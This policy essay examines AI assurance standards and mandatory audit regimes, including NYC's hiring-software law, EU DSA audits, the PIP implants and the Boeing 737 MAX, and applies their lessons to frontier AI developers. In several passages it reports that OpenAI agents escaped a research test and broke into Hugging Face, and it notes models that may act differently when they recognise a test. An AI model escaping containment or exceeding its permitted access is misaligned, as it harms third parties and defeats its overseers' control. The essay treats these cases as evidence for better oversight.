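AIUC-1 mainly protects an agent's users. A customer can file a claim when an agent gives a wrong refund, but the theft of a developer's weights might harm thousands of strangers years later, none of whom would hold a policy. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that insurers can't do much about losses of that size either.

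### Safe harbours

A legal safe harbour protects a company that followed a standard if something still goes wrong, which gives companies a reason to follow one. Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A company sued over a breach can defend itself by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or FedRAMP's controls. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, can protect a company that finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one.

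Neither state accepts a certificate as enough. The company has to show that it actually conformed, so it has a reason to keep good records, and the other side can contest them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that even without a safe harbour, a court may treat a certificate as evidence of due care in a negligence case. California chose much the same weight for audits by its IVOs after dropping a stronger presumption from SB 813.

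A safe harbour based on NIST's AI framework would give companies legal protection in exchange for little weight security, because they could follow the framework's general advice without limiting who can copy the model weights. A safe harbour tied to a list of specific controls would require companies to apply those controls to every copy of the weights.

### The case for building on these schemes

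Writing a good standard takes years. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and the rules for its auditors followed only in July 2025. A new scheme for frontier AI would need criteria, trained auditors, an accreditor and a complaints procedure. The existing schemes already have all of these, as well as rules on conflicts of interest and audit time that Illinois lawmakers left out.

Much of AI assurance is ordinary security work. An auditor experienced in comparing staff records with live user accounts at banks can do the same at an AI developer. The Cloud Security Alliance has shown that a new list of AI controls can be added to an existing audit. NIST has published a table that matches its AI framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company could use the same evidence for both. Reusing evidence this way would also address part of BSA's complaint about every state creating its own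 regime.

The best-known figure on results comes from Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme that covers a short list of basic precautions. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference. The attackers that basic precautions stop are also mostly among the least capable on RAND's scale.

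### The complaint that they certify paperwork

Critics reply that auditors under these schemes mostly confirm that a company has documents and follows them. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing, too, could become a "checkbox exercise". A company under pressure to show certificates may focus on writing policies, and its best engineers may see certification as someone else's job.

OpenAI's record gives this complaint some support. Its accountants had already examined its security controls when, in November 2025, an intruder at the analytics firm Mixpanel exposed information about OpenAI's customers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it updated its compliance table, which was still full of ticks. Those ticks may all have been accurate, because the table covers products and the agents had escaped from a research test.

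So the incident is better evidence of too narrow a scope than of poor auditing. OpenAI describes its ISO/IEC 42001 system more broadly, as covering its "consumer and business AI products and models", but it is unclear whether that includes a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The complaint also fits some schemes better than others. The AI risk framework and a Level 1 self-assessment require no outside check. The complaint is less fair to a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which the accountant must test whether controls worked, and it is unfair to Common Criteria. Even ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to monitor whether its controls are effective, though its weakness is that the company chooses the controls.

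Lawmakers and buyers could deal with much of this by setting the scope of the audit themselves instead of leaving it to the company. A law or contract could require a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers every system holding a full copy of the weights and every model that can run code, whether or not it has been released. It could also require a few specific controls, such as a named list of people with access. This would use existing auditors for work they do well. Neither scheme requires the auditor to attack the network as a foreign intelligence service would, or to find out what a new model does when it recognises a test, so specialists would have to do both separately.

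### Coverage of the main security needs

The table compares what an assessor would examine under each scheme. "If in scope" means the company can define the scope to exclude the item.

| Scheme | Theft of weights | Tampering with data or code | Attacks through the product | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the company adds its own controls | Records of data's origin and quality | Only if the company adds its own controls | If in scope |
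| ISO/IEC 27001 | General access and leak controls, if in scope | Approval of changes; little on poisoning | General software security; little on prompt injection | If in scope |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Access controls tested over months, if in scope | Change controls tested over months | General controls; little on prompt injection | If in scope; absent from OpenAI's product list |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | General advice, no assessor | General advice, no assessor | General advice, no assessor | General advice, no assessor |
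| NIST overlay for AI developers | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | "Proportionate protections" | Inventory, data sources, fingerprints | Limits on access; design against attacks | Separate environments; no duty to test models that are never released |
| EU harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Not the main aim | Poisoned data and models | Inputs designed to fool the system | No |
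| Common Criteria | Only devices that guard keys or networks | Only the certified product | Only the certified product | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Level 2 | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | If in scope |
| FedRAMP | Copies inside the government service | Changes to the government service | General controls on that service | No |
| CMMC Level 2 | Only if the weights count as protected government information | The same limit | No | The same limit |
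| AIUC-1 | Not the main aim | Limited | Yes, with repeated attacks on the agent | No |

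## What mandatory audits have achieved in practice

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, but legislators elsewhere began requiring other kinds of technology audits years ago. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits at the end of 2024. In two older cases, involving breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators relied on others to do much of the checking. Mandatory checks like these can fail because of their scope, their criteria, the checker's access or independence, how breaches are detected, or the sanctions.

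### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

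The audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 mostly compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

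The formula is a clearer criterion than any yet available for frontier AI. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The share among all such employers may be even lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted an audit.

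The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets these conditions, so of two companies using identical software, only one might need an audit. A company with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

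The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine.

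The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who replaced the software.

### What the hiring audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register and some new audits had replaced old ones at the same web address. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

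Some audits had little to do with real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in some cases the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. An employer could also rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same tool, even if the data included few or none of its own applicants.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants gave no information. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere between

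*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, if 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. The true ratio to the men's 50% could then be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1, rather than the reported 0.8. If unknown applicants always belonged to one group, which is unlikely, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

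### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, judged that enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that these potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

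The department had a workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it made little use of either. It mostly waited for complaints and received few. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 line never reached the department. In one case, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer.

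The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches itself, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department asks.

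Scope and detection were the weakest elements of Local Law 144, and the sanction was hardly tested. Scope should be a much smaller problem for frontier developers, because Illinois's public list of the large ones will help outsiders see whose audit is missing. Weak detection is more likely to recur. City officials missed faults in public documents full of simple ratios, and a state official would find it harder to spot faults in a redacted report on who can read a model's weights.

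### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, for instance with the rules on illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Articles 34 and 35 also require the service to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and civic debate. These duties resemble those in a frontier AI framework because the company identifies the dangers and chooses the safeguards.

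Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 Digital Services Act audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). An auditor gives each obligation a positive, positive-with-comments or negative conclusion. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Conclusion on an obligation | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
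|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, even though most of the services' individual results were positive. In 43% of the reports, the auditor gave a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

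KPMG interprets the falling share of negative conclusions as steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms. The percentages also seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This omission matters because auditors often declined to judge the obligations most in doubt.

### Facebook's audit

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses EY's audit of Facebook as its main example. EY and Meta had agreed that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the Digital Services Act and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms where they existed. For example, Meta defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can find that Meta missed its deadline but not that the deadline is too long. Publishing the definition is still useful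 because outsiders can now dispute it.

The auditors did little hands-on testing. Large platforms must offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user, and campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. Holznagel notes that EY did not raise this problem, which a few minutes of testing on a phone could have revealed. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, which are the source of many of the risks the Act is meant to reduce. In the 2025 round, no auditor gave a negative conclusion on the rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

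Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors treated systemic risks similarly, mostly checking whether a platform had documented its procedures, not whether it had found the right risks. The auditors argue that the duties were new and had no agreed benchmarks, so a tougher opinion would have rested on their own judgement. That difficulty was real, but their approach let the platforms set the standards for judging their own work.

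### How X replaced its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for the first round. FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It reported, for instance, that X had mentioned a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating and might interpret the law differently. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

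BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any obligation the Commission is investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. BDO followed this guidance, and X's second audit report contained no negative conclusion on any individual obligation. Because the report gives no conclusion on the disputed obligations, it does not show whether X improved.

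Changing auditors is legal, and regular changes can protect independence. Seventeen of the 19 services kept the same auditor. The guidance is probably more harmful than the switching, because it removes audit scrutiny where a regulator already suspects a breach. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows it.

### Whether regulators used the findings

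Under the EU regulation on these audits, reproduced by Lexaris, audit findings are meant to inform supervision, but there is little public sign so far that they do. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency, but it relied on its own legal findings, and Albert could not tell whether FTI's criticisms played any part in the wider investigation. Total fines under the Digital Services Act have since reached €870 million, 86% of it from AliExpress and Temu (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The Commission is therefore using its power to fine, but the public record does not connect the fines to the audits.

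Independent evidence on the audits' effects is also scarce. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how the reports dealt with three duties concerning algorithms, and wrote that little was known about how well the audits ensure compliance. A third round of reports is now out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and built an AI tool to search them.

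The clearest failures in these audits were in their criteria and the auditors' independence, and both apply almost unchanged to frontier developers. The companies are few and rich, they choose their auditors, and the risks are new. An Illinois auditor will likewise judge a developer against a framework the developer wrote. If AI auditors adopted the accountants' guidance, one could decline to judge how well OpenAI contains its models because California is suing the company over that containment.

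In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will soon undergo yearly audits. These will cover its duties under the DSA, which do not include guarding the model's weights.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. FDAnews reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010. The implants carried a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired.

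TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the breast implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this view in 2017. It ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act if there are signs that a device may not comply. The court left liability to national courts (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

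French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. One found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. In 2021 another appeal ruling ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. The judges held that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Three months later, a Paris court dismissed many other claims. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. TÜV could be both a victim and negligent if a more thorough inspection would have exposed the fraud.

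The audits failed mainly in scope and access. TÜV inspected the process that PIP showed it and did not compare that process with the purchase records. PIP also chose and paid TÜV, but the court rulings do not show that the payment made TÜV lenient. The case heavily influenced the EU's later rules on medical devices (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). Those rules now require unannounced inspections.

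An auditor could similarly compare the computing time a frontier developer had bought with the training runs it had declared. But PIP made much the same product for years, which gave an inspector many chances to notice. A developer could start and finish a hidden training run between two yearly visits.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft but delegates part of the work to the manufacturers, so Boeing employees did some of the certification of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

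A flight-control program called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. According to the committee, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing played down the system's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The committee also named other causes, including pressure to compete with Airbus, a "culture of concealment" and Boeing's influence over the FAA (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

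The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". The FAA's head rejected the claim that certification was broken but conceded that it could improve.

The checks on Boeing's aircraft most obviously lacked independence, because Boeing employees did them. The criteria were also inadequate, since an aircraft could meet them and still be unsafe, and Boeing withheld information from the FAA.

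Governments delegate oversight because they lack staff and expertise, and they have even less of both in AI. OpenAI can rate the danger of its own models, including the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, much as Boeing could label its own system. Two crashes exposed Boeing's mistake, but the theft of a model's weights might never be discovered.

### The failures by element

The table sets out what went wrong in each case, including the weaker failures.

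| Element | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | PIP | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers decide whether the law applies to them | Auditors skip duties under investigation | Certifier inspected the process, not the implants | Boeing did not class MCAS as safety-critical |
| Criteria | Clear formula, no minimum result | Platforms' own definitions | Not the main failure | Aircraft met the rules but was unsafe |
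| Access | Missing or invented data | Broad legal right, little testing | Certifier did not check gel purchases | Boeing withheld information |
| Independence | Some doubts about auditors | Platforms choose; X replaced a critic | Maker hired the certifier; no proof of bias | Boeing staff acted for the FAA |
| Detection | City found one problem, the state 17 | Good on notices, poor on algorithms | Certifier missed the fraud | Only after two crashes |
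| Sanction | Rarely used | Large fines, no visible link to audits | Years of conflicting rulings | Only after two crashes |

Several of these failures would be easier to prevent among frontier developers because there are so few of them. New York City could not send an inspector to every employer, but a state could afford to repeat part of the audit at five or six companies, as researchers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. The state could also write one set of criteria for all the companies and decide for itself which systems the audit must cover.

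Monthly changes are a harder problem, because all four systems depend on the thing under inspection staying much the same. A hiring audit is valid for a year, and some employers' 2024 audits appeared to reuse data from the period covered by their 2023 audits. A yearly audit of a frontier developer is therefore better suited to access procedures, which change slowly, than to the behaviour of its models.
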